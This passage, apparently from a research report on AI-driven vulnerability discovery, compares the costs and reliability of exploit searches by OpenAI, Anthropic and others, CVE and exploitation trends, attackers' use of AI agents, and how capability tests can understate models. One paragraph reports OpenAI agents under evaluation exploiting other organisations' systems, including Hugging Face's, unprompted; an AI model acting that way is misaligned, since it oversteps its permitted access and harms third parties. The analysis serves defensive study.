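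If the July run's output had grown in proportion to its budget, $1.2 million would have bought about 390 exploits. The October run produced about 2.4 times that many, so something other than spending must account for the difference. A better model is a likely cause. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel vulnerabilities* identifies the October model as GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI announced the day after publishing the Linux results. It scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. But OpenAI may also have improved the pipeline between runs, and larger runs often yield less per dollar, so the factor of 2.4 is only a rough guide to how much the model and pipeline together improved.

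A smaller run tested the pipeline on an adapted version of kernelCTF, a Google programme that pays for exploits against a hardened kernel with less code exposed to attack. In 112 hours, it produced 21 root exploits and 25 information leaks for $32,936, or about $1,570 per root exploit. Hardening did not make each exploit much more expensive than in the main run. It did reduce the number of exploits the agents found, although the much smaller budget must account for some of the drop.

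### Cheaper searches and smaller claims

In early 2026, Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to search OpenBSD for flaws. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in roughly 1,000 runs, at a total cost of less than $20,000, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS and browser*. The flaw lets a remote attacker crash the machine but not take it over.

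With the unsuccessful runs included, the flaw cost up to $20,000 if the search found nothing else of value, and less if it did.

Anthropic also measured the cost of exploitation alone. It gave Mythos Preview 100 Linux flaws that were already public. The model classified 40 as potentially exploitable and built working root exploits for more than half of those. One exploit took less than a day and cost less than $2,000. OpenAI's October figure of $1,280 also covers finding the flaw, but it is an average over a large run, whereas Anthropic's is an upper limit for one case.

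Earlier cost figures come from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In August 2025, DARPA reported that the seven finalists' systems had found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source projects and patched 43 of them, at an average of about $152 per task. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The $152 is the cost of attempting a task, so it can't be compared directly with a cost per vulnerability.

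The security company depthfirst claims a much lower cost of about $1,000 for 21 findings in the video software FFmpeg, or about $48 each. This is a vendor's figure for one project, and a finding requires much less work than a root exploit.

| Search | What counts as a result | Stated cost | Cost per result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on Linux, July 2026 | 166 root exploits | $513,690 | $3,090 |
| OpenAI on Linux, October 2026 | 948 distinct flaws with root exploits | $1,213,430 | $1,280 |
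| OpenAI on kernelCTF | 21 root exploits | $32,936 | $1,570 |
| Anthropic on OpenBSD | A remote crash | Under $20,000 | Under $20,000, if it was the only useful result |
| Anthropic on known Linux flaws | One root exploit | Under $2,000 | Under $2,000 |
| depthfirst on FFmpeg | 21 findings | About $1,000 | About $48 |

OpenAI compares its costs with what security contests pay. Pwn2Own has paid $20,000 for a Linux root exploit and TyphoonPWN has paid $70,000, so OpenAI values the 948 exploits at between $18.9 million and $66.3 million. This assumes that the last exploit would sell for as much as the first. Contests pay well because such exploits have been rare, and offering 948 at once would lower the price.

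The estimate for kernelCTF is more plausible. The programme had accepted 26 confirmed root exploits using unknown flaws in 2026, so OpenAI's 21 would not have overwhelmed it. OpenAI estimates that its exploits would have earned about $1.5 million, about 45 times their cost in credits. But OpenAI adapted the test environment, and Google would still have had to accept the exploits.

### What the prices leave out

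All these amounts mainly cover running the models. They exclude most of the human work, which can cost as much as the computing. If a specialist took four hours to review each of OpenAI's 948 findings at $150 an hour, the review would add $600 to the cost of each finding, an increase of nearly half.

*Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how the security firm Trail of Bits cleared the schedules of dozens of its engineers to search open-source software with OpenAI's models. In the first week, they found hundreds of bugs in 19 projects, submitted 64 code changes and filed 51 public issues, with many more findings awaiting disclosure. If only 24 engineers had each worked 40 hours at $150 an hour, their time would have cost $144,000, or about $1,250 for each of the 115 public submissions. Including the undisclosed findings would lower the cost per submission, but the estimate suggests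 that staff costs can match the model costs of the Linux search.

Building the system adds to the cost. OpenAI's July run may have helped its engineers improve the pipeline, and including that run would raise the cost per flaw found in the October run from $1,280 to about $1,820, excluding salaries. Models can now do some of the building. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber, with limited guidance, set up a testing lab for Trail of Bits in less than a day. Trail of Bits engineers estimated that building the same lab by hand would usually take at least several weeks.

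The cost of failed searches is the hardest to estimate, because companies rarely announce that a search found nothing. If a company ran five equally expensive searches and published only the one that succeeded, its real cost per finding would be five times the published figure. Selective publication is less of a concern for OpenAI's kernel work than for a single figure from a vendor, because OpenAI has published three Linux runs with very different results.

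The $1.2 million figure is also based on the price OpenAI set for API credits, so the run may have cost the company less. Outsiders could not yet buy the model, so those without access could not have repeated the run.

### Which results other people have confirmed

Lbath and colleagues rate demonstrations of vulnerability research on three scales, which makes the claims easier to compare. The first scale measures autonomy, from A0, where the system contributes nothing, to A5, where it chooses its own targets and works across many of them for long periods. At A2, the system carries out steps that a person specifies. At A3, it plans and runs the whole task, but a person prepares each target or helps when it gets stuck. At A4, it completes the task on a given target alone. A person can check the results afterwards without lowering the level.

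The second is their scale of correctness, which is based on precision. It rises from "capable" to "expert", with a top category for expert precision in code that specialists and fuzzers had examined for years. The third scale grades the evidence as the developer's own report (E1), a report with details that others can check (E2), or independent confirmation (E3).

In early 2024, most systems were at A2. For example, they drafted a fix after another tool raised an alert. The first A3 agents appeared later that year. The table shows some of the main advances in vulnerability discovery since then.

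| Date | Autonomy and correctness | System | Share that held up | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | A3, expert | RepoAudit | 94% | Maintainers |
| June 2025 | A4, capable | XBOW | 72% of 886 closed reports | Companies receiving the reports |
| August 2025 | A4, expert | An agent for Android apps | 97% | The system's own checks |
| May 2026 | A4, expert in long-audited code | Claude Mythos Preview | 90.6% of 1,752 findings | Independent firms |

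The Mythos Preview result is one of the best supported. Independent firms confirmed about 1,590 of the 1,752 findings they assessed. If those findings were typical, about 90.6% of the model's findings were real, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. Anthropic's larger claim, that the model found thousands of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities, rests partly on findings that these firms had not assessed. In an earlier check, contractors reviewed 198 findings and gave 89% of them the same severity rating as the model. That shows the model could rate the severity of its findings well, but it doesn't show how many flaws it reported by mistake.

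By these definitions, OpenAI's Linux search belongs at A4, since OpenAI chose the kernel and the agents did the rest until the final review. The correctness of its findings is harder to rate, because OpenAI's own staff reviewed the exploits and the 61 fixes in the main kernel are independent evidence for only 6% of the flaws. Outside evidence supports a larger share of the company's Firefox findings. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 high-severity flaws in Firefox, and Hardwareluxx reports that Mozilla, the browser's developer, rated the findings as severe and fixed more than 60.

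Lbath and colleagues count planted flaws, like those in DARPA's competition, as benchmark evidence. Such evidence can support a rating but does not show what a system achieves on real software. The 18 unplanted flaws are closer to the evidence Lbath and colleagues rely on.

Patching is rated slightly behind discovery. Agents reached A4 with capable correctness in October 2025. By then, Google's CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. Agents reached expert correctness in September 2026 with OpenAI's Defense Factory, where users had to withdraw only 0.53% of the fixes. The best evidence for patching is at E2, while the evidence that agents can check patches is mostly at E1. OpenAI's 948 patches therefore have less support than its exploits. An exploit either gains root or fails, but a patch can stop one exploit and still leave the flaw open to another.

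Open-weight models reached A4 with expert correctness in discovery about 14 months after the first system did. In October 2026, 94.5% of the reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro produced in a published harness on one production code base were correct. TechSpot (2026) reports that another open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had helped find more than 1,000 critical vulnerabilities in open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, but this total does not show what share of the model's reports were correct.

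The ratings involve some judgement. Claude models did most of the reading and scoring, including for evidence about Anthropic's own systems, and two of the researchers checked the results. At first, the researchers agreed with the automatic rating of autonomy in only 10 of 16 cases. After they clarified the rules and the system rescored everything, they agreed on the highest level in 15 of 16. The clearer rules may have removed real ambiguity, but they also brought the system's ratings closer to the preferences of the people checking them.

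## What cheaper discovery changes for attackers and defenders

OpenAI's October search of Linux cost about $1,280 per vulnerability with a working root exploit. The argument that prices like this will lead to attacks on a much larger scale has five steps:

1. Unknown vulnerabilities were scarce because finding them took rare skill and a lot of time.
2. AI agents make the search cheap, and many agents can search at once.
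3. An attacker needs only one flaw that the target hasn't patched.
4. Fixes reach users slowly.
5. More people can therefore attack more targets.

The first four statements are largely right. The fifth follows only if attackers were limited by their ability to find flaws, and many probably weren't.

### How well the premises hold up

When somebody keeps a zero-day secret, other people rarely find the same flaw. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that others rediscover about 5.7% of such flaws each year. Under the usual disclosure rules, a finder gives the developer time to release a fix, commonly 90 days, before publishing the details. This is safe only if nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime.

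Many more people are now finding flaws. CVE records, the entries in a public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities, credited 10,326 different finders from January to October 2026, compared with 3,987 in the same months of 2025. Finders with no earlier credit received 70% of the 2026 credits. Their share had fallen every year from 2022 to 2025, when it was 51%. The reversal is large, although only 43% of the 2026 records name a finder and a new name isn't always a new person.

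Attackers don't always pay for the computation either. Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026) summarises a November report by Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks hackers. Criminals who run models on other people's accounts have caused charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. That amount would pay for about 78 Linux root exploits at the average cost of OpenAI's search, if the criminals had an equally good model and pipeline.

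The third premise is too simple, because an attacker often needs more than one flaw. Mythos Preview's Firefox exploits would not have got past the browser's process sandbox, and OpenAI's Linux exploits require an account on the machine.

The attacker's advantage of needing only one flaw also depends on how many flaws the program has. Suppose a program has 10 exploitable flaws and an attacker has a 5% chance of finding each, which gives a 40% chance of finding at least one. If the developers fix nine first, the chance falls to 5%. But if the program has 1,000 flaws and the developers fix 90%, the attacker still has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one of the remaining 100. This assumes that the remaining flaws are as easy to find as the fixed ones, but if both sides use similar models, the developers will tend to have fixed the flaws that the attacker would have found most easily.

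Good evidence supports the fourth premise. Lbath and colleagues cite research in which a patch for software on company computers could take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines. In another study, automatic updates took 27 days to reach half of the vulnerable machines, and manual updates took 41. Verizon reports that organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025.

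These delays matter more because attackers can work out what a flaw was by comparing the code before and after the fix. Mythos Preview has written browser exploits from public patches within hours, and the open-weight model GLM 5.3 developed attacks on six Firefox releases using only information that was public when each came out.

The number of known, unpatched flaws on a company's machines is roughly the number disclosed each month multiplied by the months it takes to install a fix. If 10 flaws that affect the company are disclosed each month and it takes two months to patch each one, it has about 20 unpatched flaws at any time. If disclosures double and the company patches no faster, it has about 40. More discoveries can increase the company's exposure even if attackers don't act any sooner.

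### Which step limits an attack

After finding a flaw, an attacker needs a working exploit and a target whose vulnerable code they can reach. Once inside, the attacker has to keep the access and use it to get money or intelligence.

Many attacks don't start with a software flaw. According to ComplexDiscovery (2026), attackers got in through an exploit in 32% of the intrusions where Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, could identify the entry route. IBM's figure for its own cases was 40%. The second most common route in Mandiant's cases was deceiving people by phone. If cheaper discovery doubled the number of intrusions that begin with an exploit and changed nothing else, the total in Mandiant's data would rise by about a third.

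Attackers also had far more known flaws available than they used. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 vulnerabilities that the security company VulnCheck first saw under attack in the first half of 2026, or about 1.4 for every 100 CVE records published in that time, down from 2.7 per 100 in late 2023. Most published flaws are of little use to an attacker because, as Rapid7 explains, an exploit may depend on whether outsiders can reach the code, how the owner has configured the software and whether the attacker must log in first. Useful flaws can therefore remain scarce even when many flaws are known.

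The need to find new flaws limits some attackers more than others. Google attributed only nine of the zero-days exploited in 2025 to groups with confirmed or likely financial motives. Groups linked to China used more zero-days than those linked to any other state, mainly against security appliances and other devices at the edge of a network. According to Google's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), these devices typically lack the software that detects intruders on ordinary computers. A new flaw in one is therefore particularly valuable to a spy.

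Criminals use few zero-days. They may not need them, because passwords and old flaws are enough, or they may have wanted more but found them too expensive. Cheaper discovery would change little in the first case and a lot in the second.

Some later steps have also become faster. SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the time between one group breaking in and handing its access to another fell from hours to 22 seconds. In AISI's tests, an agent completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. Ordinary criminals are probably limited mainly by the labour of carrying out each intrusion, so agents that handle the whole attack may matter more than agents that find new flaws. In a September 2026 report that Lbath and colleagues cite, Gambit Security describes a campaign in which autonomous agents were breaking into hundreds of online retailers for $25 a target.

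### What changed in the public records

Lbath and colleagues report 89,749 CVE records for January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly count rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October. Records increased in every class of vulnerability and at about two-thirds of the largest organisations that issue them, but GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, Microsoft, Chrome and the Linux kernel together accounted for two-thirds of the increase.

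Counts also depend on what people choose to record. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) found only 8% more disclosures in the first half of 2026 than in the period before, while Garrity found 45% more CVE records than in the previous six months. Flashpoint's total of 21,667 is well below the roughly 35,000 CVE records that Garrity's figures imply, so the two sources must be counting different things. The surge looks real, but its size is less certain than the CVE total suggests.

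It is also unclear how much of the increase is due to AI. Records that name an AI system as the finder rose from 268 in all of 2025 to 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026, still only about 2.6% of the total. Most records don't name any tool, so the true share is higher by an unknown amount.

The share of records rated Critical or High in severity rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026. Lbath and colleagues found that changes in the mix of issuers and types of flaw didn't fully explain the increase. Records naming an AI system had about the same share of severe flaws as other records from the same issuers. But GTIG found that half of the flaws it considered likely AI discoveries let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that GTIG attributes this largely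 to researchers pointing their agents at sensitive code.

Reports of old flaws also rose. From July to October 2026, people reported 6 to 11 times as many severe flaws at least ten years old per month as in 2025, counting only vulnerabilities whose age is known. Most of that increase came from the overall rise in reports. Age is known for most Linux kernel records but only 2% to 3% of others, so the result may not apply to software in general.

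The usual time from report to fix hardly changed between 2016 and 2026. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors and gives them 120 days to release a fix. The median time to a fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year. In the latest quarter it was 148 days, the highest in the series, but that covers only 28 fixed flaws.

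This is weaker evidence of a steady pace than it appears. The median includes only flaws that vendors have fixed, so it can stay constant while unfixed reports accumulate. The 120-day deadline also gives vendors a reason to finish fixes in about the same number of days from year to year. None of the advisories in the sample credits an AI system, so the measure may miss the reports said to be overwhelming developers.

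The time from disclosure to attack didn't change noticeably either. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. For flaws added within 90 days of their CVE record, the median delay was 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Between 24% and 30% of each year's entries were in the catalogue by the day of the CVE record. The 2026 figures only cover flaws disclosed up to mid-July, so they can't show an acceleration in the autumn.

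Lbath and colleagues suggest that defenders may have handled more findings, and more severe ones, without slowing down. Alternatively, they suggest that attackers may not yet be using these systems at scale, or may be using them in ways the catalogues don't record.

The records aren't yet enough to settle this, mainly because so few include the tool used in a discovery or intrusion. Many attacks are also missing from them. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws against vulnerable machines it had set up to attract them, and only 12 of those flaws were in CISA's catalogue. If an attacker finds a zero-day with AI and keeps it secret, it has no CVE record until someone else notices it.

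### Why the figures on speed disagree

Mandiant's widely quoted figures suggest that exploitation has become much faster, while VulnCheck's point in both directions. The table shows what each source measured.

| Source | Measured from | Flaws included | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Release of the patch | Flaws with an observed attack, including attacks before the patch | Mean fell from 63 days in 2018 to about -7 in 2025 |
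| VulnCheck | Publication of the CVE record | All flaws newly seen under attack, however old | Median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in early 2026 |
| VulnCheck | Publication of the CVE record | The same flaws | Share attacked by the first day fell from 28.9% to 23.4% |
| Lbath and colleagues, from CISA's catalogue | Publication of the CVE record | Flaws catalogued within 90 days | Median of 2 to 5 days every year since 2022 |

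Mandiant's mean is negative because attackers exploited some flaws before a patch existed. A few long-running secret attacks can lower such a mean a lot. If attackers exploit seven flaws 10 days after the patch and three flaws 40 days before it, the mean is -5 days but the median is 10 days. A negative mean therefore doesn't show that attackers usually exploit a flaw before its patch.

The measure also counts only the first attack on each flaw. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft SharePoint before the patch and three more did so afterwards. Attacks by the three later groups don't affect the mean, however much damage they do.

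AI agents also can't have caused most of the fall in Mandiant's figure, because the mean had already reached 5 days by 2023, before such agents were finding vulnerabilities in real software. The latest figures come from investigations Mandiant (2026) carried out in 2025, before the strongest current models were available.

The one-third fall in VulnCheck's median does not necessarily mean that attackers are exploiting new flaws faster. The median covers every flaw that VulnCheck first saw exploited in the period, including some that had been public for years, so it would also fall if fewer old flaws entered the list. Garrity's other figures fit that explanation. About 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. The share exploited by the first day was also back near its 2024 level, which VulnCheck's *State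 of Exploitation 2026* (2026) reports as 23.6%.

None of these measures shows that AI made attackers faster by mid-2026.

### More exploited flaws, but few new zero-days

GTIG recorded 141 exploited flaws between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly rate rose by about two-thirds, from 10.6 to 17.6. VulnCheck's count of early attacks stayed flat, but it ends in June and includes many more minor products, such as website plugins.

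Much less of the growth came from zero-days, which rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports 22 for August alone. Without August, the 2026 average would be about 9.4, close enough to 8 that the difference could be ordinary variation. August could be the start of a change or a single busy month. GTIG warns that one campaign, or one vendor's release schedule, can move monthly figures this small.

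GTIG suggests that most of the increase came from n-days, which are publicly known flaws that some users haven't patched. It says attackers may be using AI to turn patches and public proofs of concept into exploits. But exploitation was already increasing before the 2026 models. Rapid7 (2026) found that attacks on newly disclosed severe flaws rose from 71 to 146 in 2025.

In ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026), Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam gives two possible explanations for the small rise in zero-days. AI may not yet be good enough to find many important unknown flaws, or states and exploit brokers may be finding them and keeping them secret. He thinks secrecy is less likely because so many researchers are looking for the same flaws. The searches by Anthropic and OpenAI make his first explanation hard to accept for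 the best models, but it could still be true of the models that most attackers can use.

### AI in attacks that people have caught

In May 2026, GTIG announced its first case of a zero-day exploit built with AI. A criminal group had an exploit that bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra check after a password, in a widely used open-source tool for administering computers through a web browser. GTIG has high confidence that an AI model helped find the flaw and write the exploit. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the evidence included a made-up severity score and textbook-style formatting in the code.

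Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says only that the group planned to use this exploit in a wide-scale attack, though some accounts describe it as used in the wild. The report adds that Google's discovery may have prevented the attack. Errors in the group's code would probably have interfered with it anyway. Even with an exploit for an unknown flaw, the attackers also needed valid passwords, as IANS Research's *Google Detects First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit in Active Campaign* (2026) points out.

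Investigators recognised the exploit partly because the criminals carelessly left in the made-up score. A more careful group would have deleted it, so known cases may be a small and unrepresentative sample. DIGIT quotes GTIG's chief analyst as saying that for every zero-day traced to AI, "there are probably many more out there". He may be right, but a lack of known cases is not evidence of how many are hidden.

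In November, GTIG reported what it called the first observed attack in which an AI system found and exploited vulnerabilities without human intervention. GTIG had found an exposed server with a group of agents connected to several locally run models. The agents compared software before and after security patches to identify the flaws, then developed exploits that the system could launch automatically. From the server's activity, GTIG judged that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Because the agents worked from existing patches, the case is stronger evidence that slow patching is dangerous than that unknown flaws are cheap to discover.

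GTIG also found attackers using ready-made open-source harnesses. One attacker used CAIRN in intrusions against organisations including US aerospace companies. A different group customised PentAGI and used it from late August to early October to look for weaknesses in organisations across Asia. These harnesses find relatively simple vulnerabilities and adjust their next steps based on the results. Attackers can therefore already get the kind of software that improved results in laboratory tests, though GTIG's findings don't show how much it helped them.

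The Decoder describes a public plugin for Claude that contains more than 85,000 past vulnerability cases from WooYun, a Chinese reporting platform, and is meant to help models analyse code. The collection resembles the solved cases behind EvoHunt's playbooks, but access to past cases doesn't guarantee better results. In Fan and colleagues' tests, lessons shared between targets often helped less than trying again.

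The clearest case of agents completing an attack came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating found and exploited unknown vulnerabilities in other organisations' systems, including Hugging Face's, although nobody had told them to. Hugging Face and METR confirmed this independently. The case shows what a leading laboratory's agents can do with its resources, but not what criminals are doing now. Recorded Future (2026) concludes that AI mostly added to established methods of attack in the first half of 2026, and Lbath and colleagues found no source that attributes a measurable share of intrusions to AI agents.

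### When several people find the same flaw

PHP2Shell, a severe flaw in the core of PHP, the programming language behind a large share of websites, became public in October 2026. The vulnerable code was more than ten years old. According to AI Central (2026), the security firm Calif found the flaw in August with GPT-5.6 Sol, and researchers at Wiz found it independently days later with Gemini 4 Argon. Lbath and colleagues count three parties that reported it within six weeks. Attempts to exploit the flaw began before the agreed publication date.

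If others rediscover 5.7% of secret flaws a year, the chance that anyone rediscovers a particular flaw within six weeks is about 0.7%. Among 90,000 flaws, hundreds would still be rediscovered that quickly by coincidence, so one such case doesn't prove that the rate has risen. OpenAI's search of Linux is better evidence, since other people may have independently discovered up to 403 of the 948 flaws it found.

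A higher rate of rediscovery would make it riskier to keep a flaw secret while the developer prepares a fix. At the old rate, the chance of someone else finding the flaw during a 90-day wait is about 1.4%, and at ten times that rate it would be about 13%. The Linux kernel's developers already ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as public.

Faster disclosure also puts customers who patch slowly at risk. Hacktron's AI agent discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software during a defensive search, and one group of attackers exploited it within four days of the public disclosure. Five more groups did so within a week.

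So far, attackers have exploited few of the flaws that AI systems found and researchers published. Garrity counted 14 among 1,061, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for other vulnerabilities. This suggests that such flaws aren't unusually attractive to attackers. The count provides little evidence about flaws that attackers find themselves, since those don't appear in lists of researchers' discoveries.

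More rediscovery also helps defenders in one respect. When different people tend to find the same flaws, a developer who fixes one is more likely to remove a flaw that an attacker was keeping for later.

### What defenders can do that attackers can't

A software company has its complete source code, its internal tests and the people who wrote the program. It can scan a new version before release, so some flaws never reach users or need a patch. It can also fix a flaw once for all its customers, while each group of attackers has to search for flaws itself or obtain someone else's results. Attackers have the same access to open-source code as defenders, but they can't stop others from getting the fix.

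Companies seem to have begun using these advantages, judging by public records. In 2026, vendors and projects issued 2.8 times as many CVE records for their own software as in the previous year. Between 2019 and 2025, that number had never grown by more than 1.3 times in a year. Outside researchers and similar issuers issued 1.6 times as many records in 2026 as the year before. Lbath and colleagues conclude that code owners have probably gained the most from AI discovery so far. Three vendors also shipped many times more fixes for their own code than before.

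In 2026, Chrome's developers fixed reports that named an AI finder in a median of 16 to 26 days, compared with 36 to 45 days for external reports overall. So AI findings don't have to take longer to fix, though the reports that named an AI finder may have been more urgent or come with better evidence.

The next table shows how many reports of flaws in other people's software led to a fix, according to Lbath and colleagues. The figures for OSS-Fuzz, Project Zero and syzbot (an automatic tester for the Linux kernel) date from before AI discovery became common.

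| Programme | How the reports arrived | Reports | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | Built into the project's own work | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | Curated | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| Google's Big Sleep | Curated | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain | Curated | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| syzbot, within 90 days | In bulk | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| Patch the Planet | In bulk | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
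| Anthropic, after review by a firm | In bulk | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |
| XBOW on HackerOne | In bulk | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |

Maintainers fixed 58% to 94% of the curated reports but 5% to 26% of those sent in bulk. The programmes differ in the severity and validity of their reports and in the projects they cover, so careful selection may not explain the whole gap. Maintainers have also had less time to fix the bugs in recent reports. But syzbot's fix rate was already low before it used language models, which suggests that the problem is the volume of reports and not just the way AI writes them.

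Even when a low share of reports leads to fixes, the total can be large. Anthropic's two groups of reports led to 629 fixes, compared with 82 for Big Sleep. But about 6,000 reports from Anthropic and Patch the Planet haven't led to fixes. Some may be duplicates or false alarms. The rest describe real flaws that someone else may find before the maintainers get to them.

Garrity used similar figures to argue in mid-2026 that AI discovery was overhyped. Anthropic had announced 23,019 findings, of which only 126 had become published CVE records and one was known to have been exploited. But the number of published flaws depends on how many findings people have processed as well as how many were worth reporting, so a low number could mean that the findings were poor or that the maintainers were overwhelmed. About 90% of the Mythos Preview findings that were independently reviewed held up, so poor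 quality probably doesn't explain most of the gap between announced and published findings.

In an earlier study of 4,080 released security fixes, about 7% did not completely remove the vulnerability. An organisation that pays only for more discoveries may therefore achieve less than one that also pays people to review reports, write patches and apply them to older versions of the software.

Francis deSouza of Google Cloud expects AI to make code harder to exploit once developers routinely use it while writing software. He calls the period before then a "critical window of risk" (deSouza, 2026, *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*). How long that period lasts depends partly on how many flaws existing software contains.

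### Whether the bugs will run out

Some practitioners expect the surge of discoveries to end once AI has searched existing code. Others, including Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, doubt that fixing one bug at a time will ever end it. The security writer Bruce Schneier described the underlying disagreement in 2014 as whether vulnerabilities are sparse or plentiful. If they are sparse, each fix noticeably reduces what attackers can find, but if they are plentiful, attackers can use another.

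Studies from before AI agents disagreed about whether mature software runs out of vulnerabilities to find. A 2005 study found no clear sign that it does, but a 2006 study of OpenBSD found that the rate of discovery fell after years of audits. OpenBSD may have been an exception, because its developers are unusually careful about security. Mythos Preview later found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, which shows that flaws can remain even after the rate of discovery falls. People may only have found most of the flaws that their methods could find.

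Researchers can estimate how many flaws remain in a program from the overlap between separate searches. If two teams independently find 100 flaws each and have 10 in common, the program probably contains about 1,000 (100 × 100 / 10). If they have 50 in common, it probably contains about 200. Rediscovery was rare in the past, which suggested a large supply of flaws, while the overlap in OpenAI's Linux search suggests a smaller one. But the method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. Teams with similar models will tend to find the same easy flaws and so underestimate how many difficult ones are left.

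Discoveries haven't started to decline overall. CVE records were still rising in October 2026, and each of OpenAI's three Linux searches produced more root exploits than the one before. These increases don't show that the supply of vulnerabilities is endless, because better models and larger budgets could produce them even as the supply shrinks. On 8 November, Linux creator Linus Torvalds wrote in a weekly update that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true". ITPro describes this as cautious optimism, but it was a comment, not a measurement, and a backlog can shrink for a while before a better model finds more vulnerabilities.

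Developers also add flaws as they write new code. The number of vulnerabilities falls only if they remove them faster than they add them, so preventing new ones may matter as much as searching for old ones. Google has done this on Android by writing more new code in languages that prevent most memory errors. Such errors accounted for 76% of the platform's vulnerabilities in 2019 and less than 20% in 2025. Developers can also delete code that users don't need, which removes any flaws in it without anyone having to find them. In one study, researchers built versions of the Linux kernel for particular uses, which cut the amount of code exposed to attack by 50% to 85%.

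## Testing, releasing and restricting models whose ability can be raised later

Before releasing a model, a developer usually tests it in one harness with one token budget. Users can then change both, and those who have the weights or can buy fine-tuning can change the model too. A model that passed its test can therefore exceed the developer's capability limit a few weeks later, even if nobody has released a new model.

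AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If the developer restricted only models that succeed more than 20% of the time, a test with 2 million tokens would leave this one unrestricted. But if every doubling of the budget adds the same number of percentage points, as it roughly did in AISI's tests, the model gains 5.4 points per doubling and crosses the threshold at about 14 million tokens, which would cost about $3 per attempt at the average price of AISI's runs. Someone could also make five attempts with 2 million tokens each, and at least one would succeed 23% of the time if the attempts were independent and the tasks equally hard.

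The threshold is also flawed because a success rate means little without the token budget for each attempt. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts, with a budget of 2 million tokens each, uses up to 40 million tokens per success on average. If it succeeds in 30% of attempts with a budget of 50 million tokens each, it uses up to 167 million. A criminal with many possible targets would prefer the shorter attempts, which the model could already make when it passed the test. A developer worried about attacks on many targets should therefore also set a threshold for the average number of tokens used per success.

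### Testing for gains that come later

The simplest remedy is to raise the token budget until the success rate stops rising. Five attempts at each of AISI's 96 narrow security tasks, at $10 per attempt, would cost $4,800. Raising the limit from 50 million to 400 million tokens per attempt would increase the cost to about $38,000 if most runs used their full budget. A large developer can afford that, but the success rate may still be rising at that limit. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI suggests estimating the results of long runs from shorter ones, which would be cheaper but would give wrong estimates if the trend changed beyond the tested range.

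A developer can also add a safety margin by restricting models that score well below the threshold. This requires no extra testing, but it restricts some models that would never have reached the threshold. The right margin is also hard to determine. GPT-5.4 went from 4 working exploits to 23 with its playbook. To allow for a gain that large, a developer with a 20% threshold would have to restrict models at 3.5%. GPT-5.5 gained only 2% from better instructions in Galea Curmi and Wilde's tests, and allowing for that gain would mean restricting models at 19.6%. Developers could make a better estimate by measuring how much their previous model's scores rose in the months after its release.

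Testing after fine-tuning matters most for models whose weights will be public. It can be cheap, since Normann and colleagues' final model cost about $121 to train, but the result depends on the tester's data and skill. When OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible in 2025, it could not use training methods that did not yet exist. Testers also need to remove the model's refusals, which can hide its ability. For this reason, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) switched off the safeguards on American closed models when comparing them with the open-weight Kimi K3.

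Further training can quickly make a test out of date, as with the models of the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that this open-weight model was about as capable at security work as Claude Opus 4.6. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the company said the new model's security skills emerged during post-training, the stage that follows a model's basic training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had deliberately let the model practise security tasks, so "emerged" may understate the company's role. Other changes between the versions may also have helped.

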